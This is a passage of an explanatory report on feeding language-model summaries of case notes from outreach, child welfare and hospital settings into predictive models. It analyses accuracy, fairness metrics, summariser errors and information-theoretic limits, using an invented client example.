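# Machine-written summaries of case notes as input to predictive models: what they add, what they lose and how to check them

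## What happens when a model reads a summary instead of the case notes?

Case notes are the free-text entries that a caseworker or clinician writes about a person over time. Hospitals, child welfare agencies and homelessness charities all keep them, usually alongside a structured record, which holds data about the same person in fixed fields such as age, diagnosis codes or past placements. Most models that predict an outcome, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, use the structured record because conventional statistical models need data in columns. Large language models make it possible to use the notes. One model, the summariser, condenses a long run of notes into a short paragraph, and a second, the predictor, estimates the outcome from that paragraph. The same language model can do both jobs.

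### What case notes look like

Street outreach workers look for people who sleep rough and try to connect them with housing. Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Causal Annotations*, describe a New York charity, Breaking Ground, whose workers write a note after every interaction. A cohort of several hundred clients had hundreds of thousands of notes. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) describes a city where a call centre, a street outreach group and the shelters all carry out intakes, so several services add to one person's history.

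In child welfare, the notes tend to be fuller. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a Canadian agency that held 52,748 notes on 720 families, about 73 per family. Notes in a sample of 100 cases averaged 252 words, which puts an average family's file at about 18,000 words. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, studied 310 families at an agency in the American Midwest. The longest file there had over 38,000 words even after the researchers removed the most common words. Several staff contribute to each file, follow set headings when recording a parent's visit, and use shorthand for people and teams ("MGM" for a maternal grandmother, "FPS" for Family Preservation Services).

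Hospital notes contain a lot of repeated text. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched 104 million notes for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. They found that 50.1% of the text was duplicate, and nearly half of that came from a different author's note. Clinicians copy text forward to keep important facts in view, but they copy mistakes too, and after enough copies nobody can correct a mistake everywhere it appears.

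Patient charts can be too long for some models to read in full. *Call me Dr Ishmael* (Patterson, Hekman and colleagues, 2024) found that the median emergency visit at a large US health system in 2022 began with 359 earlier notes on file, or 58,662 words. In nearly one visit in five, the chart was longer than *Moby Dick*. In a quarter of visits, it exceeded 279,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), more than twice what GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, could accept. Newer models take longer inputs, but an agency with sensitive files may prefer to run a small model on its own machines, as Moon and colleagues did.

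Besides being long, case notes contain abbreviations, hedged wording and gaps that make them hard to interpret. Researchers cited in *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* counted as many as 750 abbreviations in 100 discharge summaries, and others found that local general practitioners routinely misread six common ones. *Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools* gives an example of hedging from a scan report, "this may possibly be an ischemic infarct", and reports that such wording caused errors in text-reading software. Gaps are ambiguous because a month without a note may mean that nothing happened or that nobody could find the client.

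### From notes to risk score

Take an invented client, Teresa, a woman in her fifties who sleeps near a city library. Her outreach team wants to know which clients are likely to be on the street two years from now. By 31 May it holds these notes on her:

| Date | Worker | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | A | Met T at library steps. Declined shelter, says last one wasn't safe. Took socks, water. |
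| 19 March | A | Talked 20 min. Might want housing, "maybe, if it's my own door". Thinks SS card is at sister's. |
| 2 April | B | Declined shelter, says last one wasn't safe. No ID yet. Reports MS, no meds. |
| 23 April | B | Birth cert came. T signed housing app. Psych eval 7 May. |
| 8 May | A | Missed eval. Friend says T in hosp since 5 May. Will rebook. |
| 30 May | A | Not at library. No contact. |

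Worker B may have copied the first line of the April entry from the March entry, so a reader cannot tell whether Teresa refused shelter once or twice.

The pipeline starts by collecting every note written before a cut-off date. The cut-off matters because a later note might record the housing placement itself, and the predictor would then have the answer in front of it. The software puts the notes into a prompt, along with an instruction such as "Summarise these outreach notes in under 70 words; cover housing, health and contact with services; add nothing." The summariser returns:

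> Teresa stays near the library and has declined shelter because she felt unsafe. She wants her own housing and signed a housing application in April. She missed a psychiatric evaluation on 7 May and the team has since lost contact. She has multiple sclerosis. A substance use counsellor supports her.

The summary reads smoothly, but parts of it are wrong. The software passes it to the predictor with Teresa's structured record: she is female and over 50, she was first seen in 2021, she has had eleven earlier contacts, and her best earlier placement was a shelter. The predictor returns a risk score of 0.64, an estimated 64% chance that she will still be on the street in two years. A manager sees her score in a list with everyone else's.

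### How the summary reaches the predictor

The summary can go straight into a prompt that asks a language model for the prediction. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, wrote out each outreach client's structured record as text, added a summary of the notes and asked a language model to pick one of four levels of housing placement. A fixed template is enough to turn columns into sentences, as *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026) describes for heart failure patients. Its prompt asked for only a 1 if the patient would die within three months of discharge or a 0 if the patient would survive. Such an answer doesn't rank people by risk, so a team that wants a ranking has to ask for a probability or look up the probability the model gave to each possible answer.

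Alternatively, a language model can turn the summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A conventional classifier then learns which patterns of numbers go with which outcomes. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) applies this method to 15 clinical prediction tasks, but uses whole health records written out as text instead of summaries. The researchers put a question before each record, such as whether the patient will return to hospital within 30 days, so the embedding depends on both the task and the patient. Teresa's paragraph would become hundreds or thousands of numbers, which no caseworker could check by eye.

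Answers in table columns are easier to inspect. In *Paging Dr. GPT*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini clinicians' discharge summaries for 14,011 heart patients. The model rated each patient's risk of death, risk of readmission and overall health from 1 to 100. These ratings became columns in a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives each column a weight and adds up the results. The ratings were coarse, though. For over 99% of patients, the rating for risk of death took one of just eight values. For Teresa, the columns might hold yes/no answers to whether she has signed a housing application or refused a service. The outreach data that Nwankwo and colleagues used already has columns like these, drawn from the notes, so the notes and the structured record overlap.

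### Scoring the predictions

If the predictor is itself a language model, a developer can use it zero-shot, with instructions only, or fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the task with known outcomes. Zero-shot use suits an organisation with few past outcomes, but the model then relies only on its general training. With fine-tuning, the model learns local patterns, including any unfairness in who got housed.

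Studies in this field often use four measures of success, which can give conflicting results. Suppose a charity has ten clients, two of whom will find permanent housing. The predictor ranks all ten by how likely they are to be housed and places those two first and fourth. The charity flags the top two clients in the ranking.

| Measure | What it captures | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all clients classified correctly | 8 of 10 = 0.80 |
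| F1 | Balance of precision (share of flagged clients who are housed) and recall (share of housed clients flagged): 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | Both are 1 in 2, so F1 = 0.50 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random housed client ranks above a random unhoused one; guessing gives 0.5 | 14 of 16 pairs = 0.875 |
| AUPRC | Average precision down the ranking, taken at each housed client | (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.75 |

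A predictor that flagged nobody would also have an accuracy of 0.80, but its F1 would be zero. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a predictor works when one outcome is much more common than the other.

AUROC can also mislead, because it can stay the same when positive cases become rarer and harder to find. Suppose there are still two housed clients but ten times as many unhoused ones, so that 20 of the 80 unhoused clients, rather than two of eight, rank above the second housed client. AUROC is still 0.875, but AUPRC drops to about 0.55 because the charity must now go 22 places down the list to find the second housed client. Real results show the same sensitivity to how common the outcome is. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) reports predictions of 30-day readmission from unprocessed notes in two hospital datasets. Where 24.7% of patients returned, AUROC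 was 0.802, AUPRC 0.598 and F1 0.57. Where only 6.6% returned, AUROC was 0.712, which seems only modestly lower, but AUPRC was 0.157 and F1 0.22. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of positive cases, so both predictors scored about 2.4 times chance on that measure, but the second would still overwhelm a ward with false alarms.

### Replacing the notes or adding to the record

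A summary can replace the notes, or it can be added to a structured record that the predictor already had. In *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction*, Yoon, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced long psychiatric records with summaries and fine-tuned the predictor on those. The main concern with this approach is how much useful information the summary loses, so the fair comparison is with a predictor that reads the full notes. Lee and colleagues added summaries to a structured record. A summary used this way has to contribute something the columns lack, so the comparison is with a predictor that uses the record alone. A summary of Teresa's notes that gave only her age and her last shelter stay could be accurate but add nothing to a record that already contained both.

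Anderson and colleagues predicted death within a year with an AUROC of 0.829 from 70 columns of structured data, 0.866 from the model's three ratings and 0.886 from both together. The ratings clearly added to the structured data and were better predictors on their own. But no version of the predictor read the discharge summaries in full, so these results don't show how much information was lost by using the ratings instead of the full text.

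### Omissions, distortions and fabrications

An omission is a fact in the notes that the summary leaves out. Teresa's summary omits that she was in hospital from 5 May, which explains why she missed her evaluation on the 7th. Without that fact, she seems not to have bothered to turn up. The summary also omits the socks and water. A summary has to leave most things out, so the number of omissions matters less than whether they bear on the outcome.

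A hallucination is any statement in a summary that the notes do not support. Some hallucinations are distortions, which alter something in the notes, such as a date, a negation or a degree of certainty. In the notes, Teresa "might want housing, 'maybe, if it's my own door'", which the summariser turned into "wants her own housing". Other hallucinations are fabrications, which have no basis in the notes. Teresa's summary mentions a substance use counsellor, but no entry in the notes refers to a counsellor or to substance use.

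The mention of multiple sclerosis is harder to classify. Worker B wrote "MS", which can also stand for morphine sulfate, as *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* points out. Multiple sclerosis is the more likely reading of "Reports MS, no meds", but the summariser presented this guess as a fact. If the guess is wrong, the mention is a distortion.

### When no person reads the summary

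A caseworker who read this summary before visiting Teresa might catch its faults, because she might remember the hospital stay, or wonder who the counsellor was and open the notes. The predictor uses the mention of the counsellor as input without checking it against the notes. In an automated pipeline, nobody has to read the summary, because the manager sees only the score.

Scale makes this worse because one summariser with one prompt is apt to repeat the same mistake wherever the same wording turns up, whereas different caseworkers will misread a file in different ways. Moon and colleagues asked a language model to summarise each child welfare note and then judge whether the summary showed progress on a task in the family's plan. They had replaced people's names with labels to protect privacy. When a task belonged to one particular parent, the model accepted notes in which anyone had done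 it. It also missed relevant notes because it could not connect a hospital's acronym with mental health treatment. The model made these errors even though the full note stayed in the prompt throughout.

Nwankwo and colleagues found that four language models all scored outreach notes too low when the notes showed the most progress towards a housing application. They compared trained annotators' scores, on a scale from −1 to 4, with those of the models, which read the notes directly rather than summaries. The smallest model, before any fine-tuning, scored the notes with the most progress 0.92 points too low and the rest only 0.12 too low. An ordinary conversation scores just under 1 and signed paperwork 2.5, so an error of 0.92 would remove more than half the difference between Teresa's chat in March and her signature in April. Because the errors run in one direction, adding more clients does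 not average them out, and they are largest for the clients who have made the most progress.

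## Do summaries of case notes improve predictions in social services?

The most direct evidence comes from the street outreach audit by Lee and colleagues, who ran the same language models with and without summaries of the notes. Summaries raised the accuracy of models that were not trained on housing outcomes, but did not improve the one model that was, which was also the most accurate predictor in the audit.

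### The outreach audit

The audit covers 471 clients of Breaking Ground, the New York charity. For each client, the predictor had to predict the highest level of housing the person would reach by 2021: 0 for the street, 1 for another temporary place such as a hospital, 2 for a shelter or transitional housing, and 3 for permanent supportive housing. The structured record included the client's age range, race and gender, the date of first contact, the number of contacts before 2019 and the highest placement before 2019. Four of its yes/no fields recorded whether the case notes mentioned a housing application, a refusal of services, an important document such as a Social Security card, or benefits.

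The cohort includes only clients who stayed in contact with the team from 2019 to 2021. Lee and colleagues describe this as at least one contact a month. Nwankwo and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, describe it as one contact every six months, which fits better with their count of 131 clients whom the team met only once or twice in the first half of 2019. On either definition, the cohort leaves out people who lost contact with the team, as Teresa had by 30 May. A charity making predictions at the start of 2019 could not have known whom to leave out, so the audit's accuracies may not hold for a full caseload.

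Lee and colleagues tested two Llama models, one with 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 70 billion. They ran both models zero-shot and also fine-tuned the larger one. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a conventional classifier in which many decision trees vote, on the structured record alone. They used 75% of the clients for training, 10% for validation and 15% for the final test. In some runs, they also told the language model which structured field the random forest had found most important, which was the highest placement before 2019.

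| Predictor | Record only | Record and summary | Record, top field named | Record and summary, top field named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot 17B | 33.1% | 47.0% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Zero-shot 70B | 23.2% | 30.8% | – | – |
| Fine-tuned 70B | 70.2% | 68.6% | 69.7% | 68.6% |
| Random forest | 61.2% | – | – | – |

Summaries added 13.9 percentage points to the accuracy of the smaller zero-shot model and 7.6 points to that of the larger one. Both models had very low accuracy without summaries, and the larger one did slightly worse than the 25% expected from picking one of the four levels at random. Even with summaries, both were well behind the random forest, which used no text. A charity with a few hundred past outcomes to train on would do better with the random forest.

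Naming the top field in the prompt raised the 17B model's accuracy by 28 points, twice as much as adding the summaries did. The field was already in the record the model read, so the hint added no new information about the client. This suggests that the zero-shot model's main weakness was in weighing the facts it had. It also makes the gain from summaries hard to interpret, because they may have supplied new facts or only drawn attention to facts already in the record. Once the prompt named the top field, adding summaries lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 59.7%. A model given this hint is not strictly zero-shot, because the hint came from a forest trained on past outcomes, but an experienced outreach worker could probably have supplied the same hint.

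The wording of the prompt may also have lowered the zero-shot models' scores. Nwankwo and colleagues print a prompt for the same prediction task, but its levels don't match their coding of the outcome. The data code a client whose best placement was a shelter as 2, while the prompt puts emergency shelters at level 0, transitional housing at level 1 and "rapid re-housing", a form of time-limited rental assistance, at level 2. If Lee and colleagues used this wording, a zero-shot model could have predicted a shelter stay correctly and still been marked wrong. A fine-tuned model would have learned the real coding from its training examples. A model prompted to focus on the earlier placement would also have had a better guide to the coding, because the dataset records earlier placements on the same scale as the outcome.

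Adding summaries to the fine-tuned model lowered its accuracy from 70.2% to 68.6%. Its F1, which here combines the scores for the four levels, fell from 0.546 to 0.504, just below the forest's 0.510. Lee and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model with summaries can improve accuracy. That model was more accurate than the forest and the zero-shot models, but less accurate than the same fine-tuned model without summaries.

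Accuracy also doesn't show how far off the wrong answers were. Lee and colleagues report the root-mean-square error, a measure of average error that gives extra weight to large misses. Dividing its square by the share of wrong answers shows how large a typical miss was. When the fine-tuned model with summaries was wrong, it was off by about 2.2 levels on a scale from 0 to 3, so many of its mistakes must have confused the street with a shelter or permanent housing, or the reverse. Summaries barely changed this, since its typical miss without them was 2.3 levels. The zero-shot 70B model with summaries was wrong far more often, but only by about 1.3 levels, probably because the zero-shot models tended to answer 2.

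### Why summaries did not help the fine-tuned model

Lee and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model had already learned the task from known outcomes, so the summaries mainly added noise, meaning details that have no bearing on housing. This is plausible because about 350 clients is a small training set for a model with 70 billion parameters, which could easily pick up accidental patterns in the text. But Lee and colleagues also use noise to explain results that point in opposite directions. They inferred that the 17B model was less sensitive to noise because it did better with summaries than the 70B model. They also inferred that noise can mislead smaller models, because naming the top field helped the 17B model with summaries. The 17B model was already ahead without summaries, so noise is not needed to explain its lead.

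The summaries may also have been redundant. Four structured fields already came from the notes, and they cover much of what a summary about progress towards housing would mention. Teresa's summary would add that she has a health condition and felt unsafe in a shelter, which may or may not affect where she ends up. A zero-shot model might benefit from having the same facts repeated in plain prose, but a fine-tuned model has less to gain because it has learned from examples how much weight to give each field.

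The drop could also be due to chance. If the test set was 15% of the clients, it held about 71 people, so a drop of 1.6 percentage points is a net loss of about one correct prediction. In a test set of that size, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way.

The test may not have been a single pass over 71 people, because no whole number of correct answers out of 71 gives 70.2%, 68.6% or any of the other accuracies in the table. The figures may be averages over several runs. Repeated runs on the same 71 people would not narrow the margin of error much, because most of the uncertainty comes from who happened to be in the test set. Even if the test had covered all 471 clients, the margin would be about 4 points, more than twice the drop in accuracy.

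The same caution applies to the zero-shot gains. In a test set of 71 people, the 17B model's gain of 13.9 points amounts to about ten people, and the 70B model's gain of 7.6 points to about five. If the results being compared came from two separate groups of that size, a difference of up to about 16 points could arise by chance. The audit probably tested the same clients each time, which makes the comparison more precise, so the 17B model's gain is probably real, but the 70B model's is less certain.

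The notes may also have contained little that a summary could add. Nwankwo and colleagues expect them to be only weakly informative about placement. Outreach workers can help a client complete an application, but the result then depends on how much housing is available and on another agency's decisions, neither of which is in the notes from before 2019. When Nwankwo and colleagues used the same data to estimate the effect of outreach on housing, estimates from the structured record did about as well as those that drew on language models. They also found that models larger than 70B performed about the same, which suggests that a more capable model would not have solved the problem.

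Chance alone could explain the small drop. Redundancy and the weak link between notes and placement explain the lack of any gain better than noise does, though the audit cannot distinguish between them. Two further runs would help. One would remove the four fields drawn from the notes, after which the summaries should start to improve accuracy if they were redundant. The other would replace each client's summary with another client's, which should do little further harm if the summaries were mostly noise.

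### Comparisons the audit leaves out

Lee and colleagues did not test a predictor that read the notes themselves, so we cannot tell whether the summariser dropped useful information or the notes never contained it. Using the full notes might have improved the predictions or worsened them, since a shorter text can make it easier for a model to find what matters.

They also report no majority-class baseline, the score for always guessing the most common level. If six in ten test clients ended up at the same level, the forest's 61.2% would barely beat that baseline. An even more useful baseline would predict that each client's highest placement will be the same as before 2019. The 17B model, with only the top field named as a hint, reached 61.5%, almost the same accuracy as the forest, which had trained on hundreds of outcomes. Both may have done little more than repeat the earlier placement.

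The audit also does not check the summaries against the notes. Trained annotators have labelled some of the charity's notes, but they did so to measure progress towards housing. The summaries could have contained many errors like those in Teresa's, or hardly any, and readers could not tell which from the results. Nwankwo and colleagues print a summary prompt that feeds the notes to the summariser in batches and asks for an overview that caseworkers can read at a glance. A client with a long history could therefore end up with several partial summaries, none of them written for prediction.

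### Did summaries make the predictions fairer?

The audit's most favourable result for summaries concerns fairness. Lee and colleagues measured the equality of opportunity gap, which compares how often a predictor is right about people who reached the same level of housing. Suppose 20 clients in a test reached permanent housing and the predictor identified 12 of them, a rate of 0.60. If five of the 20 were women and it identified two of those, the rate for women was 0.40 and their gap at that level is 0.20. In symbols, the gap for group *g* at level *c* is

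|TPR(*c*, *g*) − TPR(*c*)|

where TPR stands for the true positive rate, another name for recall. Lee and colleagues compared men with women, and Black, white and other clients. They report the mean gap, which averages across levels, and the maximum, which picks out the worst case.

| Predictor | Record only: mean / maximum | Record and summary | Record, top field named | Record and summary, top field named |
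|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot 17B | 0.028 / 0.088 | 0.044 / 0.125 | 0.042 / 0.141 | 0.032 / 0.155 |
| Zero-shot 70B | 0.012 / 0.112 | 0.039 / 0.109 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned 70B | 0.071 / 0.209 | 0.021 / 0.097 | 0.042 / 0.157 | 0.060 / 0.470 |
| Random forest | 0.071 / 0.174 | – | – | – |

In the fine-tuned model, summaries cut the mean gap from 0.071 to 0.021 and more than halved the maximum, a large improvement for a loss of 1.6 points in accuracy. But when the prompt contained a summary and named the top field, the maximum rose to 0.470, which means that for at least one group at one level, the predictor's success rate was 47 percentage points away from the rate for everyone. The mean was only 0.060, so a charity that looked only at the average would have missed this. Lee and colleagues suggest that naming the top field upset the balance the model had learned between the fields, and that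 earlier placements partly reflect unequal access to housing in the past.

Summaries had the opposite effect in the zero-shot models, where the mean gap grew from 0.028 to 0.044 in the smaller model and from 0.012 to 0.039 in the larger one. This doesn't necessarily mean that the summaries introduced bias. The zero-shot models often answered 2, and a predictor that answered 2 for everybody would have no gap, because it would be equally right or wrong about every group. Their small gaps therefore partly reflect how little they distinguished between clients. Summaries led them to give more varied answers, which left more room for the groups to differ.

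The gaps are harder to estimate than the accuracies because each one depends on fewer people. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, so a test set of 71 would include about 14 women, or three or four at each level if they were evenly spread. One more correct prediction at a level could then change the women's rate by 0.25 or more, so a maximum gap of 0.470 could come from one or two people. A maximum as low as 0.097 would be surprising in a single test of 71 people, which also suggests that the published figures are averages or cover a larger group. The fairness gain is promising, but to establish it, someone would need to repeat the audit and report the size of each group.

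In most of the models, the predictor identified women's outcomes less often than men's, and the difference was largest after fine-tuning. Differences by race were smaller. Lee and colleagues attribute the gender gap to the small number of women in the training data. They oversampled women until there were about 70% as many as men, but this did not consistently improve fairness or accuracy. Oversampling does not add information about women the charity never met, so the shortage of women in the data could still explain the gap.

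A separate measure, statistical parity, compares how often the model predicts each level for different groups, regardless of their real outcomes. Summaries barely changed the fine-tuned model's average gap on this measure, which fell from 0.027 to 0.025.

Neither measure tests whether the placements themselves were fair. Equality of opportunity treats the recorded placement as the correct answer. Lee and colleagues note that discrimination by landlords can affect who gets housed. If landlords turned away Black clients, a model that learned to predict this could still have a gap of zero. Lee and colleagues also report that the explanations the models generated for their predictions did not mention race or gender. This is weak reassurance, because a model's explanation may leave out factors that influenced its answer.

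### The objection from child welfare

The outreach notes were short and heavily redacted, and Lee and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to longer, more narrative notes. Child welfare files are both, and some researchers who have studied them oppose using them for prediction at all. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, 2024) tested whether notes could predict if children would return to their birth parents. They had notes and outcomes for 277 families at an agency in the American Midwest, and more than 80% of the cases ended in reunification.

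In this study, the researchers used a topic model, rather than language model summaries, to reduce each family's file to 19 numbers. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to appear together. Each number showed how prominent a topic, such as arranging visits or transporting children, was in the file. They then trained random forests and another type of classifier on these numbers, on scores from two standard risk questionnaires, and on combinations of the numbers and scores. Parents fill in one of the questionnaires and caseworkers the other.

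The best model using the parents' questionnaire had an accuracy of 86.4%, but it identified only 16.7% of the cases that did not end in reunification. The percentages imply that it identified one of six such cases in a test set of 44 families. Always predicting "reunified" would have given the same accuracy. The best model using the notes had a lower accuracy, 70.2%, but identified 35.7% of the cases without reunification, or 5 of 14. Always predicting "reunified" would have given an accuracy of 83% on its test set.

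Moon and colleagues concluded from this test and from reading the notes that case notes are unsuitable for predicting outcomes. They point out that the 35.7% detection rate is lower than the 50% expected from guessing each outcome half the time. But guessing would also misclassify half of the reunified families, whereas the notes model misclassified 23% of them. Averaging the accuracy for the two kinds of family gives 56% for the notes model and 50% for guessing. The notes therefore seem to carry a weak signal, but even that is uncertain because there were only 14 cases to find, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 65%.

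Adding the questionnaire scores to the notes removed most of this signal. The combined models identified at most 9% of the cases without reunification. The comparison is imperfect because fewer families had questionnaire scores and the test sets were different. Still, here too, combining text with structured data did not improve on the better of the two alone.

The test is also better evidence about the 19 numbers than about the notes. Caseworkers at this agency use their notes as evidence when they recommend whether a child should go home, and the researchers used each family's whole file. A person who read the last few entries could probably predict many of the outcomes. A topic model can detect that a file contains a lot about visits, but not whether the visits went well. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that the topic scores hid much of the detail in the notes. A language model's summary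 could keep that detail, so their result does not show that summaries would fail.

Their other argument does apply to summaries, because it concerns what caseworkers write down. Some workers recorded how children felt on the way to see their parents, while others recorded only the travel arrangements. Workers left out details when there was a criminal investigation, and they may also have played down how much pressure the agency put on parents. The researchers cite police reports in which one officer described a home as in fair condition with food, while another described the same home as dirty and without food. Even an accurate summary of either report would pass on that officer's view as a fact about the family.

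*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023), by several of the same researchers, gives a similar warning to those who hope that narratives could make risk scores fairer and more complete. In one example, parents grew frustrated because a caseworker had put personal comfort ahead of running joint supervised visits. A model given only a record of the frustration might count it against the parents. The paper also notes that a worker may write down an event, such as a child being bullied at school, only because it happened that day. A model could wrongly treat it as a sign of risk at home.

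Some evidence suggests that text from caseworkers does not always make predictions less fair. Moon and colleagues cite work by Field and colleagues, who found that adding text to administrative data may reduce racial disparities in predictions of which children will be removed from home. In the outreach audit, the fine-tuned model's average gap also shrank when it had summaries.

But the audit does not answer the main objection, because it compared results by clients' race and gender, not by who wrote the notes. If one outreach worker recorded every refusal and another recorded only the successes, their clients could get different predictions for the same behaviour. The audit's measures would not detect this unless the difference followed clients' race or gender. A charity could check by comparing error rates across workers, or by testing whether predictions change when two workers describe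 the same client. Outreach notes also serve a different purpose from child welfare notes, which may become evidence in court. The audit reports no gain in accuracy from the fine-tuned model that might outweigh these concerns.

### Labels instead of summaries

A language model can also reduce each note to a label, and an agency can combine the labels into a score. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) did this in *The Accuracy Trap* with 37,201 notes on 583 families in Toronto. As in the earlier Canadian study, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each note showed progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that the model judged to show no progress.

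The study asks what happens when an agency uses such a score to ration help. Families served by teams in Inner Toronto had an average score of 0.443, compared with 0.385 for those in Outer Toronto. When there was room for 95% of families, the agency would select 97.0% of the inner group and 93.9% of the outer group. With room for only 5%, it would select 9.1% and 3.2%, so a family in the inner group was almost three times as likely to get help. The researchers derive a general rule for groups whose risks follow bell curves:

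*D* ∝ exp(*t* × *ρ* × Δ)

*D* is the ratio between the two groups' chances of selection, *t* is the cut-off score, *ρ* is how closely the score tracks true risk, and Δ is the difference between the groups' average risks. A bell curve falls away more and more steeply towards its end, so a small difference in averages has more effect on who is above the cut-off when the cut-off is higher. The rule implies that when help is scarce, a more accurate score can make selection more unequal. Permanent housing is scarce too, so if summaries did make a housing predictor more accurate, they could widen the gap between groups' chances. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the groups really differ in need.

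None of this shows that the labels improve predictions. The researchers never compared the Toronto risk score with a later outcome, such as whether a child came to harm or the family returned to the agency, or with a score built from structured data alone. In the same paper, they tested a model of breast cancer deaths on patients it had not trained on and found an AUROC of 0.847, but they did no equivalent test of the child welfare score. To study the effect of accuracy, they added random noise to the score and treated the original version as the most accurate. This shows how noise changes a ranking, but noise would have the same effect if the original ranking were wrong.

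The labels themselves may also be unreliable. In the earlier study at the Canadian agency, Moon and colleagues compared the same model's labels with a researcher's labels for 6,031 notes. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60 for cases lasting up to 145 days but only 0.40 for those lasting 233 to 387 days. The main problem was false positives. Among notes that showed no progress, the model labelled 26.5% as showing progress in the shortest cases and 47.0% in the longer ones. It failed to label real progress in 13% to 15% of notes, whatever the length of the case.

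These errors make longer cases look safer in the risk score. If exactly half of the notes show progress for each of two families, one with a short case and one with a longer case, both should score 0.50. With the error rates that Moon and colleagues found, the family with the short case would score about 0.44 and the other about 0.34. That difference of about 0.10 comes entirely from labelling errors, and it is larger than the 0.058 difference between Inner and Outer Toronto. If one area has more long cases than the other, the errors could create a gap between them or hide a real one.

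## Can a summary predict better than the notes it came from?

A summary written only from the notes contains no facts about the person that the notes lack, so in principle it can't predict better than they do. In practice it sometimes does, because predictive models can't always process all the notes or use them well. Two hospital studies reported clear gains from replacing notes with summaries, but a later version of one study reversed its result, and in the other, nearly all the notes were too long for the models.

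### Why a summary holds no extra information

Information theory states the limit exactly, in a result called the data-processing inequality. Call the outcome *Y*, the notes *N* and the summary *S*. The mutual information I(*Y*;*N*) is the amount, in bits, by which reading the notes reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If the summariser works from nothing but the notes, then

I(*Y*;*S*) ≤ I(*Y*;*N*)

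The proof adds up the information in the two texts together, starting with either one:

I(*Y*;*N*) + I(*Y*;*S* | *N*) = I(*Y*;*S*) + I(*Y*;*N* | *S*)

The term I(*Y*;*S* | *N*) is the information about the outcome that the summary adds for a reader who already has the notes. It is zero because the summariser used only the notes. The difference between the information in the notes and in the summary about the outcome is therefore exactly I(*Y*;*N* | *S*), which is what a reader of the summary could still learn about the outcome from the notes. This difference is never negative, and it is zero only if the summary keeps everything in the notes that bears on the outcome.

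Suppose a charity has 100 clients, half of whom will find housing, and the notes record who has signed a housing application. Of the 50 who signed, 40 find housing. Of the 50 who did not, 10 do. Knowing whether a client signed gives an average of 0.28 bits of information about whether they will find housing, out of a possible 1 bit. Suppose the summariser mentions the signature for only half of those who signed. The 25 clients with a mention still have an 80% chance of finding housing. The other 75 summaries cover 25 people who signed and 50 who did not, and 40% of these clients find housing. The summaries provide only 0.09 bits. Leaving out half of the signatures removes two-thirds of the information, because a summary that doesn't mention an application no longer means that the client didn't sign one.

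A summariser also brings general knowledge from its training. For example, it may spell out "SAR", which in a hospital note usually means subacute rehabilitation, a form of short-term nursing care. This helps a predictor that never learned the abbreviation, but it adds no new fact about the patient. Anything the summariser adds about the patient that does not follow from the notes is a guess, as it was with Teresa's substance use counsellor.

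The inequality does not apply if the summariser has another source of information about the patient. For example, it might read the structured record or a note written after the cut-off date, or it might have seen the patient's outcome during training. A summary could then predict better than the notes, but the comparison would be unfair.

### Why predictors fall short of the limit

The inequality describes what an ideal reader could learn from each text. Real predictors are far from ideal, most obviously because many can read only short texts. Many models in hospital research descend from BERT, a 2018 language model that reads at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words, and the software usually cuts off the rest. The comparison is then between a summary of the whole record and a fragment of it. Since both come from the same notes, the inequality doesn't settle which is more informative.

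When notes are too long for a model, the choice of which text to keep affects its predictions. *Making the Most Out of the Limited Context Length* (2023) tested two models with limited input length on different kinds of hospital notes. Discharge notes predicted readmission better than nursing notes did, although nursing notes still gave an AUROC above 0.7. The first nursing notes of a stay predicted readmission about as well as the last ones, so a hospital could estimate the risk early.

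A shortage of training cases has a similar effect. A predictor trained on only a few hundred people can easily give weight to the wrong words among the thousands in their notes. A summariser selects much of what matters in advance, but with enough data a predictor can learn to do this itself. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023) describes a model that researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, trained on the system's own unprocessed notes. The paper reports AUROCs from 0.787 to 0.949 on five tasks, including readmission and death in hospital, all above those of conventional models.

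A simpler predictor may also do better with full notes. *Resource-Conscious Modeling for Next-Day Discharge Prediction Using Clinical Notes* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models that read notes written after spine surgery. The best one, with an AUROC of 0.80, counted words, gave rarer words more weight and passed the counts to a set of decision trees. It outperformed fine-tuned small language models. Counting words also has no length limit. If a small language model does badly with full notes, the problem may therefore be the model, and summarizing the notes is only one way to fix it.

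Repeated text and shorthand make notes harder to predict from, even when the notes fit within the model's input limit. A sentence that clinicians have copied into ten notes takes up ten times the space and can outweigh a new one. A predictor gets no information from "AMS" unless it has learned that the letters stand for altered mental status.

### When the predictor can read the full notes

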